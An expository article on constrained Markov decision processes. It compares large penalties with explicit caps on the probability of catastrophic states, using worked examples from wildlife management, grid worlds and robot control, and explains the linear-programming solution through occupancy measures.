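# Constrained Markov decision processes for bounding the probability of catastrophic states

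## Decision processes with catastrophic states

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of repeated choice under uncertainty. At each step, a planner observes the state of a system, picks an action and collects a reward. The system then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the present state and the action. The planner looks for the rule for choosing actions that gives the most reward on average. Operations researchers have used MDPs since the 1950s, and ecologists, economists and computer scientists now use them too.

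In a constrained MDP, the planner still maximizes expected reward, but may choose only among policies that keep another expected quantity below a stated level. Here that quantity is the probability of a catastrophe, such as a crash, an explosion or the extinction of a species. An ordinary MDP has no such limit, so a policy can do well on average and still carry a considerable chance of an irreversible outcome.

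### A manager and a tiger population

*A primer on partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs)* (Chadès, Pascal and colleagues, 2021) introduces ecologists to POMDPs through the example of a manager who looks after one local population of Sumatran tigers. In the simplest version, the manager always knows whether any tigers are left, so the system has two **states**, extant and extinct. At each time step (for example, a year), the manager chooses between two **actions**, doing nothing or paying for measures against the threats to the tigers.

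The **transition probabilities** describe what happens next. If the manager does nothing, an extant population dies out within the year with probability 0.1. Management lowers this to 0.05816. An extinct population stays extinct whatever the manager does. These figures come from *When to stop managing or surveying cryptic threatened species* (Chadès, McDonald-Madden and colleagues, 2008). The word "Markov" refers to the assumption that the chance of extinction next year is the same whether the tigers have survived for two years or for fifty. If history matters, the modeller has to include it in the state.

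The **reward** is a number attached to each state and action. An extant tiger population is worth 175.133 a year and management costs 18.784, so a year of managing an extant population yields 156.349. An extinct population yields nothing, or a loss of 18.784 if management continues.

A **policy**, written π, assigns an action to every state. It is deterministic if it always gives the same action in the same state, and randomised if in at least one state it chooses the action at random with fixed probabilities. The tiger manager has only four deterministic policies, and two of them waste money after extinction. In *Which States Matter?*, Nicol and Chadès (2012) modelled a larger problem, in which a manager of sea otters off the coast of Washington state can each year make oil spills rarer, make them less damaging, bring in fifty otters from elsewhere, or do nothing. Assuming the manager can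 count the otters perfectly, the best policy they found was to bring in otters while the population is below about 497 and to reduce the damage from spills once it is larger.

To compare policies, the planner needs a single number for a whole stream of rewards. The usual choice is the expected discounted sum. A **discount factor** γ between 0 and 1 multiplies next year's reward once, the reward of the year after twice, and so on. The **value function** of a policy gives the resulting expectation for each starting state:

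V^π(s) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … | s₀ = s ]

Nobody has to add up infinitely many terms to find it. The value of a state equals the reward collected now plus the discounted average value of wherever the system goes next:

V^π(s) = r(s, π(s)) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) V^π(s′)

with the sum running over all possible next states s′. For the tigers, Chadès and colleagues set γ at 0.95. If the manager protects the tigers for as long as they exist, the value V of an extant population satisfies V = 156.349 + 0.95 × 0.94184 × V, since the population survives the year with probability 0.94184 and extinction contributes nothing. This gives V ≈ 1,485. Doing nothing gives V = 175.133 + 0.95 × 0.9 × V, or about 1,208. The manager should pay for protection while there are tigers, and stop when there are none.

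Listing every policy in this way soon becomes impractical, because the number of possible policies grows exponentially with the number of states and actions and with the length of the time horizon (Williams and Brown, 2022, *Partial observability and management of ecological systems*). Planners instead use a shortcut due to Richard Bellman. They replace the policy's action in the equation above with whichever action makes the right-hand side largest, start from any guess at the values, and apply the equation repeatedly until the values converge. The actions that achieve the maximum then form an optimal policy.

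The discount factor γ matters a good deal for what follows. *Complex decisions made simple*, Marescot, Chapron and colleagues' guide to these methods for wildlife managers, relates it to a yearly discount rate r by γ = 1/(1 + r). The guide reports that conservation biologists tend to set γ to 1, which values a tiger in the next century as much as a tiger today, while most economists recommend a lower figure.

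### Catastrophic states and the risk of a policy

A planner may want to avoid certain states entirely. Taleghan and Dietterich (2018), in *Efficient Exploration for Constrained MDPs*, call these **catastrophic states** and give examples from conservation: the extinction of a species, the long-term establishment of an invasive species, and severe wildfire. Geibel and Wysotzki (2005), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, call them "error states" and give the example of a chemical plant that may explode when temperature or pressure exceeds a threshold. Unless stated otherwise, once the process enters a catastrophic state, it either ends or stays there permanently.

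The modeller decides which states count as catastrophic. For the tiger manager, local extinction is permanent because the model includes no way to recover from it. A manager who can bring in fifty otters from another healthy population might reasonably treat the loss of a local population as a setback rather than a catastrophe.

The **risk** of a policy, ξ(π), is the probability that the process ever enters a catastrophic state when the planner starts from the given state and follows π:

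ξ(π) = P( s_t is catastrophic for some t | s₀, π )

The probability of ever reaching extinction depends on the time horizon. Over unlimited time, it is exactly 1 under both sensible tiger policies, because a population that faces at least a 5.8% chance of extinction every year will eventually die out. Over ten years, it is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, if the manager does nothing, and about 45% under constant management. No policy built from these two actions has a ten-year risk below about 45%, because management is the safer action in every year. A later section discusses how to choose the horizon.

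Risk in this sense is different from variability. Much of the literature on risk-sensitive planning deals with the variance of the total reward or with its worst outcomes, and neither necessarily tracks the probability of a catastrophe. Geibel and Wysotzki illustrate this with a small simulated grid, described below, in which some squares are error states and others are goals. A policy that headed for the error states as fast as possible had no higher variance than one that headed for the goals as fast as possible, because a policy that reliably reaches error states also has predictable results.

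### Risk as a second value function

Geibel and Wysotzki proved that risk, although a probability, is a value function computed from a signal other than the reward. It can therefore be handled with the same mathematics as expected sums of reward.

Set the reward aside and introduce a cost. Charge 1 when the process enters a catastrophic state, charge 0 at every other step, end the process after the charge, and do not discount. Now look at the total cost of a single run. If the run meets a catastrophe, the total is 1, because the charge falls once and nothing can follow it. If the run never meets one, the total is 0. The expected total is therefore

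1 × ξ(π) + 0 × (1 − ξ(π)) = ξ(π)

which is the risk. (In the original proof the charge falls one step later, as the process moves from the error state to an empty final state. This makes the formula come out at 1 for a run that begins in an error state, and changes nothing else.)

Taleghan and Dietterich write risk as the sum, over all time steps, of the probability of being in a catastrophic state at that step, with an optional discount factor. They also assume that the process never leaves such a state. Taken literally, this definition would count a tiger population that dies out in year 3 of a ten-year run eight times, once for each year from the third to the tenth, so the expected total could be far greater than 1. The sum is the probability of entering a catastrophic state only if each run that enters one is counted once, on entry, and without discounting.

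With the cost in place, everything that works for reward works for risk. The recursive equation carries over: the risk from a given state is the average of the risks of the states that may come next, where a catastrophic state has risk 1 and a safe final state has risk 0. For tigers that face a yearly extinction probability p, the risk over n years is

ξₙ = p + (1 − p) ξₙ₋₁, with ξ₀ = 0

Without management, the probability of catastrophe is 0.1 after one year, 0.19 after two and 0.271 after three. With management, it is 0.058, 0.113 and 0.165. A planner can use the same methods to search for the lowest-risk policy as for the highest-reward policy. If the transition probabilities are unknown but a simulator is available, the planner can estimate a policy's risk by running it many times and averaging the costs, which gives the fraction of runs that ended in catastrophe.

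Every policy has an expected reward and a risk, both of which are expected sums over the same runs. Risk is defined without reference to reward, so neither value determines the other. Because risk is an expected sum, a limit on it is a limit on an expected cumulative cost, which is the kind of limit that constrained MDPs handle.

### Why the highest expected reward can come with a high risk

A planner who maximises expected reward has some reason to avoid catastrophe, because a process that has ended yields no further reward. Williams and Brown make this point about waterfowl hunting in North America. They call the aim of maximising total harvest over many years "intrinsically conservation oriented", because later harvests depend on the birds left alive this autumn.

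This protection is only as strong as the future reward at stake, though. In the tiger example, skipping management for one year saves 18.784 but raises the chance of extinction by 0.04184. Extinction would forfeit the discounted value of having tigers next year, so the expected loss from skipping is 0.04184 × 0.95 × 1,485, or about 59, which makes management worthwhile. If the manager cares less about the future, with γ = 0.7, the value of an extant population falls to about 473 if nobody protects it. The expected loss from skipping is then about 14, which is less than the saving, so a manager who maximises reward leaves the tigers unprotected. The switch occurs at a discount factor of about 0.775, which is a discount rate of 29% a year.

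Few managers are that impatient, but a higher management cost can have the same effect. If γ stays at 0.95 and the yearly cost of management rises from 18.784 to anything above about 48, doing nothing again has the higher value. The ten-year risk of extinction then rises from 45% to 65% only because management costs more. Nobody has decided that a 65% risk is tolerable, and the calculation never used that figure.

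*A Note on the Extinction of Renewable Resources* (Cropper, 1988) shows that harvesting a renewable stock to extinction can be more profitable than preserving it, even for a sole owner who bears the whole loss if it disappears. When the stock needs some minimum size to survive, extinction is the more profitable plan for any sufficiently small initial stock, whatever the discount rate, so the value of future harvests may not lead even a patient owner to preserve it.

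Geibel and Wysotzki's six-by-six grid shows the same thing with random moves. Error states line the left and bottom edges, one goal lies in the corner next to them, and a second goal lies in the opposite, safer corner. Entering a goal gives a reward of 1, everything else gives 0, and γ is 0.9, so a nearer goal is worth more. Each move has a 21% chance of going in one of the three unintended directions. Entering an error state ends the run without a penalty.

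The policy with the least risk had an average value of 0.442 over the starting squares, and its risk stayed below Geibel and Wysotzki's threshold of 0.13 from every square outside the error states. The policy with the highest value reached 0.46, partly by sending the agent along the dangerous edges towards the nearer goal, and its risk exceeded the threshold from two squares. The gain is about 4% in a toy problem, but a planner who considered only value would have chosen this policy without knowing its risk.

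### Four policies

The rest of the argument needs an example with more to choose from than the tiger manager has, and with rounder numbers. Suppose that a planner, starting from a fixed state, has four deterministic policies:

| Policy | Expected reward | Risk ξ |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.20 |
| D | 8 | 0.15 |
| B | 7 | 0.05 |
| C | 2 | 0.04 |

The figures are invented for illustration. The expected reward already accounts for any reward lost to a catastrophe, but it includes no additional penalty for the catastrophe itself.

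None of the four is better than another on both reward and risk, since each step down the table lowers both. Moving from D to B reduces reward by 1 unit and risk by ten percentage points, while moving from B to C reduces reward by 5 units and risk by only one percentage point.

A planner who only maximises expected reward picks A, and one run in five ends in catastrophe. There are two common ways to account for this risk. The planner can subtract a penalty M from the reward whenever a run enters a catastrophic state, and then maximise as before. Or the planner can set a cap τ and choose the policy with the highest expected reward among those whose risk is at most τ. The following sections compare the two, beginning with the penalty.

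## What a large penalty for catastrophe does

Subtracting a penalty M for entering a catastrophic state requires no new method, because the penalised problem is still an ordinary MDP.

Taleghan and Dietterich call giving catastrophic states a large negative reward a standard approach, and they object to it. They argue that it is equivalent to the "Big M" method, which enforces a requirement in linear programming by penalizing violations with a very large number M. The result is a **lexicographic preference**, meaning that the planner ranks policies by risk first and compares rewards only between policies with the same risk. They add that the penalty doesn't quantify the risk or determine whether any policy controls it.

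### How the penalty becomes a ranking by risk

Since risk is the expected total of a single charge of 1, a single charge of M costs M times the risk on average. The planner therefore maximises

V(π) − M·ξ(π)

where V(π) is the expected reward without the penalty. (This assumes that the planner does not discount the penalty. Many planners do, and the consequences appear further below.) The four policies from the previous section then have these scores:

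| Policy | Reward | Risk | M = 20 | M = 100 | M = 500 | M = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.20 | 6 | −10 | −90 | −190 |
| D | 8 | 0.15 | 5 | −7 | −67 | −142 |
| B | 7 | 0.05 | 6 | 2 | −18 | −43 |
| C | 2 | 0.04 | 1.2 | −2 | −18 | −38 |

A has the highest score while M is below 20. At M = 20 it ties with B, since 10 − 0.20 × 20 and 7 − 0.05 × 20 both equal 6. B then leads until M reaches 500, where C draws level. Beyond 500, C wins for every M, and its lead only grows: it is 5 points at M = 1,000 and 9,995 points at M = 1,000,000. (D never comes first. The section on tuned penalties explains why.)

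Giving up 5 units of reward to lower the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point is sensible if the planner thinks a catastrophe is worse than losing 500 units. But a planner who sets the penalty M at 1,000 because it looks safely large makes the same trade without considering it.

The argument works for any problem with finitely many policies. Let ξ₁ be the lowest risk of any policy, ξ₂ the next-lowest, and R the difference between the highest and the lowest expected reward. Now compare a policy that has the lowest risk with any riskier one. The riskier policy gains at most R in reward, and it pays at least M(ξ₂ − ξ₁) more in expected penalties. It therefore loses whenever

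M > R / (ξ₂ − ξ₁)

If several policies share the lowest risk, they all have the same expected penalty, Mξ₁, so the planner picks the one with the highest reward. The planner therefore minimises risk first and uses reward only to break ties, as Taleghan and Dietterich claimed.

In the example, R is 8 and the gap between the two lowest risks is 0.01, so any M above 800 is enough. The formula gives a larger M than necessary because it allows for a riskier policy that gains the full 8 units, while B gains only 5 over C. The argument still holds when randomised policies are allowed, because an ordinary MDP with finitely many states and actions always has a deterministic optimal policy, and there are finitely many deterministic policies.

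In *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends*, Kolobov, Mausam and Weld (2012) proved a similar result for planners that try to reach a goal at the lowest cost but may get stuck in a dead end, a state from which the goal can no longer be reached. One planner incurs a finite penalty for a dead end, and may also give up and incur the penalty whenever continuing would cost more. The other maximises the probability of reaching the goal and uses cost only to choose among policies that tie on that probability. When the penalty exceeds some finite threshold, the two planners have the same optimal policies.

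They also explain why the second planner cannot simply set the penalty to infinity. In their example, climbers on Mount Everest assign an infinite penalty to death. Every route carries some chance of death, so every route has an infinite expected cost, and the costs no longer distinguish a careful route from a reckless one. Kolobov and his co-authors therefore had to write the lexicographic ranking into the problem explicitly.

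### Why the right size of M is hard to find

The formula for M depends on the gap between the lowest and next-lowest risk, which a planner rarely knows. Finding it requires calculating the risks of the two safest policies, and of enough others to be sure that those two are the safest. A planner who knew these risks could use them to choose a policy directly and would have little use for a penalty.

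The gap can also be very small. Suppose two policies differ only in what they do in a state that one run in a million reaches, and the choice there changes the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point. Their overall risks then differ by 0.00000001. With R = 8, the formula gives an M of 800 million.

Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, derived a penalty of the same form for reinforcement learning, where an agent learns a policy by trial and error. Their "Minmax penalty" has the size

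(r_max − r_min) × D / C

Here r_max and r_min are the largest and smallest rewards for a single step, and D is the longest average time that any policy takes to finish a run from any state. The numerator multiplies D by the difference between r_max and r_min, which limits how far apart total rewards can be, so it corresponds to R. C corresponds to the gap. It is the smallest difference between any two policies in the probability of ending safely, measured for each pair from the starting state where they differ most.

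They proved that with any larger penalty, every optimal policy has the lowest possible risk, whatever the task rewards. Their converse claim, that any smaller penalty leads to a policy without the lowest risk, cannot be true in general, because a planner whose reward already favours the safest policy needs no penalty.

Their smallest example shows how the penalty needed for safe behavior depends on randomness. An agent can head for a nearby unsafe state or a more distant goal, and every step gives a reward of −1. The parameter p sets how unreliable its moves are. When p is 0, the agent always arrives where it is heading, and a penalty slightly above 2 is enough to make the goal the better choice. For larger p, heading for the goal instead of the unsafe state raises the chance of ending safely by 1 − 2p. This difference falls to 0.2 at p = 0.4 and to 0.02 at p = 0.49, and the penalty needed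 grows without limit as p approaches 0.5.

Nangue Tasse and colleagues acknowledge that calculating C requires the probability of each outcome under every policy, which is impractical in all but small problems. Their learning algorithm estimates the range of total rewards from the agent's value estimates and treats C as 1, which is correct only in a deterministic environment. In a random environment, they rely on the penalty growing as the agent has accidents and its value estimates fall. This may work well, but their proof does not cover it.

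Kolobov and his co-authors know of no principled way to choose the penalty either, although they report that a good value is usually easy to guess. They also give an example of a wrong guess. One action costs 1 and leads to a dead end half the time. Another costs 3 and always reaches the goal. With a penalty of 4, the first has an expected cost of 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3, the same as the second, so the planner could choose either, even though the first has a 50% risk of a dead end and the second has none.

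### What a penalty guarantees

A planner who does not know the gap can still say something about the policy that a penalty selects. Write π_M for that policy and π₁ for the least risky one (or the best of them, if several tie). Since π_M has the highest score, its score is at least that of π₁:

V(π_M) − M·ξ(π_M) ≥ V(π₁) − M·ξ₁

Move the risks to one side, and replace V(π_M) by the highest reward of any policy, V_max:

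ξ(π_M) ≤ ξ₁ + (V_max − V(π₁)) / M

The chosen policy's risk exceeds the lowest attainable risk by at most a fixed amount of reward divided by M. In the example, that amount is 8, because V_max is 10 and the least risky policy earns 2. With M = 1,000, the risk is at most 0.04 + 8/1,000 = 0.048. With M = 100, it is at most 0.12, although the chosen policy, B, has a risk of only 0.05. A planner who can roughly bound the rewards at stake can therefore make the excess as small as desired by choosing a large enough M.

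But this bound limits only the *excess* risk, not ξ₁, the risk that no policy can avoid. Suppose that the environment becomes more dangerous and the risk of all four policies rises by 0.37, so that C now has a risk of 0.41 and A a risk of 0.57. Each expected penalty rises by 0.37M, so with M = 1,000 every score drops by 370 points and the order stays the same. The planner still gets C, and the bound still holds, at 0.418. The calculation does not show that every available policy would now probably be unacceptable to anyone who hoped for a risk of a few percent.

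The tiger manager from the previous section is in this position. A large enough penalty on extinction within ten years leads the manager to protect the tigers every year, but the risk stays at about 45% even if the penalty rises a thousandfold. Over unlimited time, an undiscounted penalty of M lowers the value of both policies by M, so it doesn't affect which one the manager chooses.

Nangue Tasse and colleagues trained an agent in a small simulated grid, where it starts next to a square of lava and has to reach a goal. As they raised the probability that a random move would replace the agent's chosen one, the agent learned a larger penalty but still ended up in the lava more often. They define a "safe" policy as one that minimises the probability of reaching an unsafe state, so an agent can be safe by this definition and still fail often.

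Reinhardt, Anand and colleagues (2024) show in *Economic Model Predictive Control as a Solution to Markov Decision Processes* that an infinite penalty keeps a system within its permitted states with probability 1 if any policy can do so. If no policy can, every policy has an infinite cost. The planner then knows that zero risk is impossible, but not whether the lowest achievable risk is 1% or 90%. The penalty also gives the planner no reason to prefer a policy with a 1% risk to one with a 90% risk.

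A reasonable reply to Taleghan and Dietterich is that a planner can always calculate the chosen policy's risk afterwards, with the recursive equation for risk or by simulation. Combined with the bound, this can show that no policy keeps the risk within the limit. For example, if the chosen policy has a risk of 0.41 and the excess is at most 0.008, then every policy has a risk of at least 0.402. Taleghan and Dietterich use a similar check in their own algorithm, which first minimises risk alone and stops if the resulting risk is clearly above the limit.

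The objection therefore holds for a penalty used on its own. A planner who also measures the risk separately can partly overcome it, but the solution to the penalised problem is still C. If the planner could have tolerated a risk of 5%, B would have earned 5 units more than C.

### When a penalty gives a safe and optimal policy

Penalties have worked better in practice than this might suggest. Kolobov and his co-authors tried a penalty of 500 on 21 benchmark planning problems, most of which had dead ends that no policy could avoid with certainty. On every problem, the penalty produced a policy that was optimal under the lexicographic ranking, at least ten times faster than solving for that ranking directly. Nangue Tasse and colleagues compared their learned penalty with two methods that limit expected cost, using a simulated robot that had to reach a goal without hitting hazards. The robot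 with the penalty collided far less often but collected less reward.

The best theoretical case for penalties comes from *Safe Value Functions* by Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021). They ask when a penalty gives controllers (their word for policies) that never fail and earn as much as any controller that never fails. They assume that the system is deterministic, so the same action in the same state always has the same result, and that it starts in its **viability kernel**, the set of states from which some controller can avoid failure forever.

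One of their examples is a robot driving on a shelf. While the robot is on the shelf, it is inside the viability kernel, because it can stop or turn back. Once it has driven over the edge, it is outside the kernel, even before it hits the floor, because nothing it does can prevent the crash.

Their main theorem states that there is a finite threshold, p*, such that for every penalty above p*, all optimal controllers are both safe and optimal among safe controllers. It needs one more assumption, an upper limit T on the time between leaving the kernel and failing. The proof compares the values of states on either side of the kernel's boundary:

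- Inside the kernel, a safe controller never pays the penalty. The value of these states therefore never falls below what safe controllers can earn, however large the penalty is.
- Outside the kernel, every controller pays the penalty within time T. A larger penalty pushes the value of these states as low as the designer likes.

Once every state outside the set has a lower value than every state inside it, an optimal controller never leaves the set. It therefore never incurs the penalty, so raising the penalty further has no effect.

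A fifth policy, E, with a reward of 1 and no risk, illustrates this. E scores 1 for every M. It overtakes B, the last policy ahead of it, at M = 120 and has the highest score for every larger M. E is also the best policy under a risk cap of zero. So when zero risk is attainable, a large penalty and a cap of zero lead to the same choice.

The threshold depends on how far ahead the planner looks. Suppose that the planner multiplies a reward at time t by e^(−t/H), so that H measures the planning horizon, and discounts the penalty in the same way. Let r be the highest rate of reward outside the kernel. A state outside the kernel is then worth at most

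r·H·(1 − e^(−T/H)) − p·e^(−T/H)

The first term is the most that the system can collect before it fails, and the second is the penalty p, discounted for the delay. Setting this below V_min, the lowest value that any state inside the kernel has under the best safe controller, gives the threshold:

p* = (r·H − V_min)·e^(T/H) − r·H

The important part is e^(T/H), where T is the time to failure and H is the planning horizon. Massiani and colleagues gave their robot an incentive to leave the shelf. The robot loses 1 per unit of time until it reaches the far end, and gains 1 per unit of time while it falls. With H = 1 and a shelf that takes 5 units of time to cross, V_min is about −0.99. The penalty for hitting the floor has to exceed 4.4 if the fall takes 1 unit of time, about 295 if it takes 5, and about 43,900 if it takes 10.

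The growth comes from discounting, since a planner that discounts heavily gives little weight to a crash far in the future. An undiscounted penalty avoids this problem, and so does an earlier one. Massiani and colleagues advise designers to penalise the first sign of unavoidable failure, which for the robot means crossing the edge of the shelf.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) uses the same reasoning for a system that moves in discrete steps and receives a penalty at every step after it fails. A safe action earns a reward of at least r_min at every step, while an unsafe one earns at most r_max for n steps and then receives the penalty at every step. To guarantee that the safe action is worth more, the penalty per step has to exceed (r_max − r_min)/γⁿ − r_max, where γ is the discount factor. For rewards between 0 and 1 and a failure ten steps away, this threshold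 is about 0.1 when γ is 0.99 and about 164 when γ is 0.6.

The reward also matters, as Massiani and colleagues show with a simplified satellite that moves towards or away from a planet and has a small thruster. Its task is to settle at a distance of 10, where the forces on it balance, and it fails if it crashes or drifts out of radio range. The discount factor is 0.6.

If the only reward is 1 for resting at the target, any penalty above zero is enough, because a satellite that fails never gets the reward. Engineers often prefer rewards that give more guidance along the way, but these can make failing score better than staying safe. A reward of 1 for being anywhere between 9 and 11, at any speed, also goes to a satellite speeding through that band towards failure, so the penalty has to reach p = 111. Another reward deducts for high speed and thruster use. A fast satellite that could still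 save itself incurs those deductions while it slows down, so the penalty has to reach p = 136. A penalty of 100, a hundred times the size of a typical reward, would be too small in both cases.

The theorem assumes that a controller with zero risk exists. None of the original four policies has zero risk, and neither does any policy for the tigers, so the first step of the proof fails. The planner no longer has a region where it can avoid the penalty, so raising M lowers every policy's score, some more than others. A larger penalty can then do harm, as it does when C overtakes B.

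Massiani and colleagues recognise this limit. For systems with random disturbances, they expect their results to carry over if there are states from which a controller can avoid failure whatever the disturbances do. If there are no such states, they recommend limiting the risk instead, and they expect a penalty to make the resulting controllers worse. (They also show that penalties are unreliable when the permitted risk is above zero, which the section on tuned penalties takes up.)

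### The cost of a very large penalty

Planners rarely know how large M has to be, so they may pick an enormous number. In theory this does no harm to a planner who wants the lowest possible risk, but it can cause problems when a computer does the calculation.

Part of the problem is rounding error. Suppose two policies both have a risk of 0.04 and earn rewards of 2 and 3. With M at ten billion, their scores are −399,999,998 and −399,999,997. Single-precision arithmetic, which is common in machine learning, can represent only multiples of 32 in this range, so the computer stores both scores as −400,000,000. The planner then can't use reward to break ties in risk, as it was supposed to.

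Noise is a more common problem, because many planners estimate scores by simulation. Most runs incur no penalty and a few incur the full penalty M, so the average fluctuates widely. For the same two policies with M = 1,000 and no other randomness in the reward, a planner needs about 300,000 runs of each policy to estimate the difference of 1 unit between them with a standard error of half a unit. The number of runs grows with the square of M, so M = 10,000 requires about 30 million. Estimating reward and risk separately keeps the penalty from adding noise to the reward estimate.

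A large penalty also slows learning. When Nangue Tasse and colleagues tried penalties between 0 and 5 in the lava grid, the small ones led to unsafe policies and the large ones took the agent longer to learn with. Massiani and colleagues warn that an arbitrarily large penalty can also lead to poor exploration, and suggest using the smallest penalty that is large enough. Some algorithms search for that penalty by starting with a modest one and adjusting it as they run.

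The proof in *Safe Value Functions* treats the values of states inside and outside the viability kernel as independent, so a huge penalty outside the kernel does not change the values inside it. A neural network estimates all of these values with the same parameters, so changing one estimate affects the others. Massiani and colleagues leave open whether any finite penalty guarantees safe and optimal controllers when a neural network estimates the values.

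## Capping the probability of catastrophe

A planner who knows how much risk is acceptable can write that limit directly into the problem. With τ for the cap, the problem is

maximise V(π) subject to ξ(π) ≤ τ

where V(π) is the expected reward of a policy and ξ(π) is its risk, both measured from the starting state. A policy is **feasible** if its risk is at most τ.

In the example with four policies, a cap of 0.05 rules out A and D, whose risks are 0.20 and 0.15. Of the other two, B earns 7 and C earns 2, so the planner chooses B. C's risk is one percentage point lower, but differences in risk don't affect the choice among policies that are under the cap.

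Geibel and Wysotzki explain why a planner might want to keep reward and risk separate. In a chemical plant, the reward is the yield, and they think it inappropriate for this number to include a penalty for an explosion that could kill people. With a cap, the planner has to decide what probability of an explosion is acceptable, but doesn't have to measure deaths and yield on the same scale.

The capped problem is a special case of the constrained MDP. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) defines a constrained MDP as a problem in which actions bring one or more costs as well as a reward, and the planner maximises the expected total reward while keeping the expected total of each cost within its own limit. In the capped problem, the only cost is the charge of 1 for entering a catastrophic state.

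### Early history

The method for solving constrained MDPs grew out of linear programming, which maximizes a weighted sum of unknowns while keeping other weighted sums of them within limits. Kallenberg (2012), in *Derman's book as inspiration*, traces the use of linear programming for MDPs to three 1960 papers by d'Epenoux, De Ghellinck and Manne. Derman and Klein (1965), in *Some Remarks on Finite Horizon Markovian Decision Models*, pointed out that linear programming can handle many extra constraints, which are difficult to include in Bellman's method.

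Kallenberg traces work on constrained MDPs to a chapter of Cyrus Derman's 1970 book. Derman and Veinott (1972) followed with a note titled *Constrained Markov Decision Chains*. Eitan Altman's *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999) brought the theory together and extended it to problems with infinitely many states. Kushwaha and colleagues credit the constrained MDP to Altman, although his book appeared decades after Derman's.

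A typical early application of constrained Markov decision processes was minimising a warehouse's costs while keeping shortages below a given level. Geibel (2001), in *Reinforcement Learning with Bounded Risk*, used the same framework to keep the probability of entering a "fatal state" below a threshold set by the user, and he and Wysotzki developed this approach further in a 2005 paper. Kushner and Kleinman (1970), in *Mathematical Programming and the Control of Markov Chains*, had already argued that planners often need to constrain the probability of being in particular states.

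### Why the planner cannot decide state by state

In an ordinary MDP, Bellman's method finds the best action in each state separately, once the values of the possible next states are known. A cap on risk makes this impossible, because taking a risk in one state reduces the risk allowed in the others.

Suppose that the tiger manager from the first section plans for two years and wants to keep the risk of extinction in that time below 16%. Let m₁ and m₂ be the probabilities that the manager protects the tigers in the first and the second year. The tigers survive both years with probability

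(0.9 + 0.04184 m₁) × (0.9 + 0.04184 m₂)

Whether the manager can skip protection in the second year therefore depends on what happens in the first. In *Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes with State Constraints*, El Chamie and Açıkmeşe (2015) describe this difficulty for limits on the probability of being in each state at each time. They add that the constraints are non-convex, because the probability of being in a state depends on products of decisions made at different times. Without convexity, a search that improves a policy in small steps can get stuck at one that isn't the best.

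Both difficulties disappear if the planner solves for how often each state and action will occur together, rather than for the probability of each action in a given state.

### Occupancy measures

The **occupancy measure** x(s, a) of a policy is the expected number of times the planner takes action a in state s before the process ends.

In the tiger manager's problem, "extant in year 1" and "extant in year 2" are two different states. If the manager protects the tigers in year 1 and does nothing in year 2, then x(year 1, protect) = 1, because the tigers are certainly there at the start. They are still there in year 2 with probability 0.94184, so x(year 2, nothing) = 0.94184. The other two entries are 0.

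Not every set of numbers is possible, since the process can't be in a state more often than it starts there or arrives there. The **flow equation** expresses this for each state s:

Σ x(s, a) = β(s) + Σ P(s | s′, a′) x(s′, a′)

The sum on the left runs over the actions a and gives the expected number of visits to s. On the right, β(s) is the probability that the process starts in s, and the sum over all previous states s′ and actions a′ counts the expected arrivals. For the tigers in year 2, the equation is

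x(year 2, protect) + x(year 2, nothing) = 0.94184 x(year 1, protect) + 0.9 x(year 1, nothing)

Here the decisions from the two years are added together and never multiplied.

Reward and risk are also simple sums. If r(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, the expected total reward is

V = Σ r(s, a) x(s, a)

Let c(s, a) be the probability that the action leads directly into a catastrophic state. A process that ends in catastrophe enters it only once, so the planner can add up these probabilities over all visits without counting any run twice:

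ξ = Σ c(s, a) x(s, a)

If the manager protects the tigers only in year 1, the risk is 0.05816 + 0.1 × 0.94184, or about 15.2%. Protecting them only in year 2 gives the same risk, 0.1 + 0.05816 × 0.9. With the second year's reward multiplied by the discount factor of 0.95, protection in year 1 yields about 313 and protection in year 2 about 309, mainly because early protection makes it more likely that there will be tigers in year 2. Doing nothing in either year would yield 325, but with a risk of 19%. The best deterministic policy under the 16% cap is therefore to protect the tigers in year 1 and do nothing in year 2.

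(The manager stops protecting the tigers only because this small problem assigns no value to tigers that are alive after the second year.)

### The linear program

The capped problem is now a linear program. The planner chooses a number x(s, a) for every state in which the process is still running and every action, in order to

maximise Σ r(s, a) x(s, a)

subject to

Σ x(s, a) = β(s) + Σ P(s | s′, a′) x(s′, a′) for every state s

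Σ c(s, a) x(s, a) ≤ τ

x(s, a) ≥ 0 for every s and a

The first line is the expected reward. The flow equations keep the visits consistent with the starting state and the transition probabilities. The next line is the cap, and the last excludes negative numbers of visits. Without the cap, the program solves an ordinary MDP.

Once a solver has found the best x, the planner recovers the policy by working out how often each action occurs among all visits to a state:

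π(a | s) = x(s, a) / Σ x(s, a′)

If the process takes one action on three quarters of its visits to a state and another action on the rest, the policy chooses between them with probabilities 0.75 and 0.25. If the process never visits a state, the formula would divide by zero. *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) allows any action there, because the process cannot reach the state. A cautious planner might still choose the least risky action, in case the model is wrong.

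Searching over x does not miss any policies that matter. For problems with a fixed number of steps, *Compositional Planning for Logically Constrained Multi-Agent Markov Decision Processes* (2024) explains that every policy has an occupancy measure that satisfies the flow equations, and that every non-negative solution of these equations is the occupancy measure of some policy, which may be randomised and change over time.

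The linear program also stays small. With 100 states and four actions in each, it has 400 unknowns, 100 flow equations and one cap, while there are more than 10⁶⁰ deterministic policies. Linear programming is useful here because it can include the cap, although Kushner and Kleinman found it generally slower than Bellman-style methods for problems that both can solve.

Some details can lead to a wrong answer:

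- **The starting state matters.** In an ordinary MDP, one policy can be the best from every starting state. Kallenberg notes that this is generally false once there are constraints. Suppose one run in ten reaches a dangerous region. A planner with a cap of 5% could accept a risk of 50% there, as long as the rest of the process was safe. The same behaviour would break the cap if the process started in that region. Geibel and Wysotzki therefore also consider a stricter problem, in which the risk has to be below the cap from every state in a chosen set.
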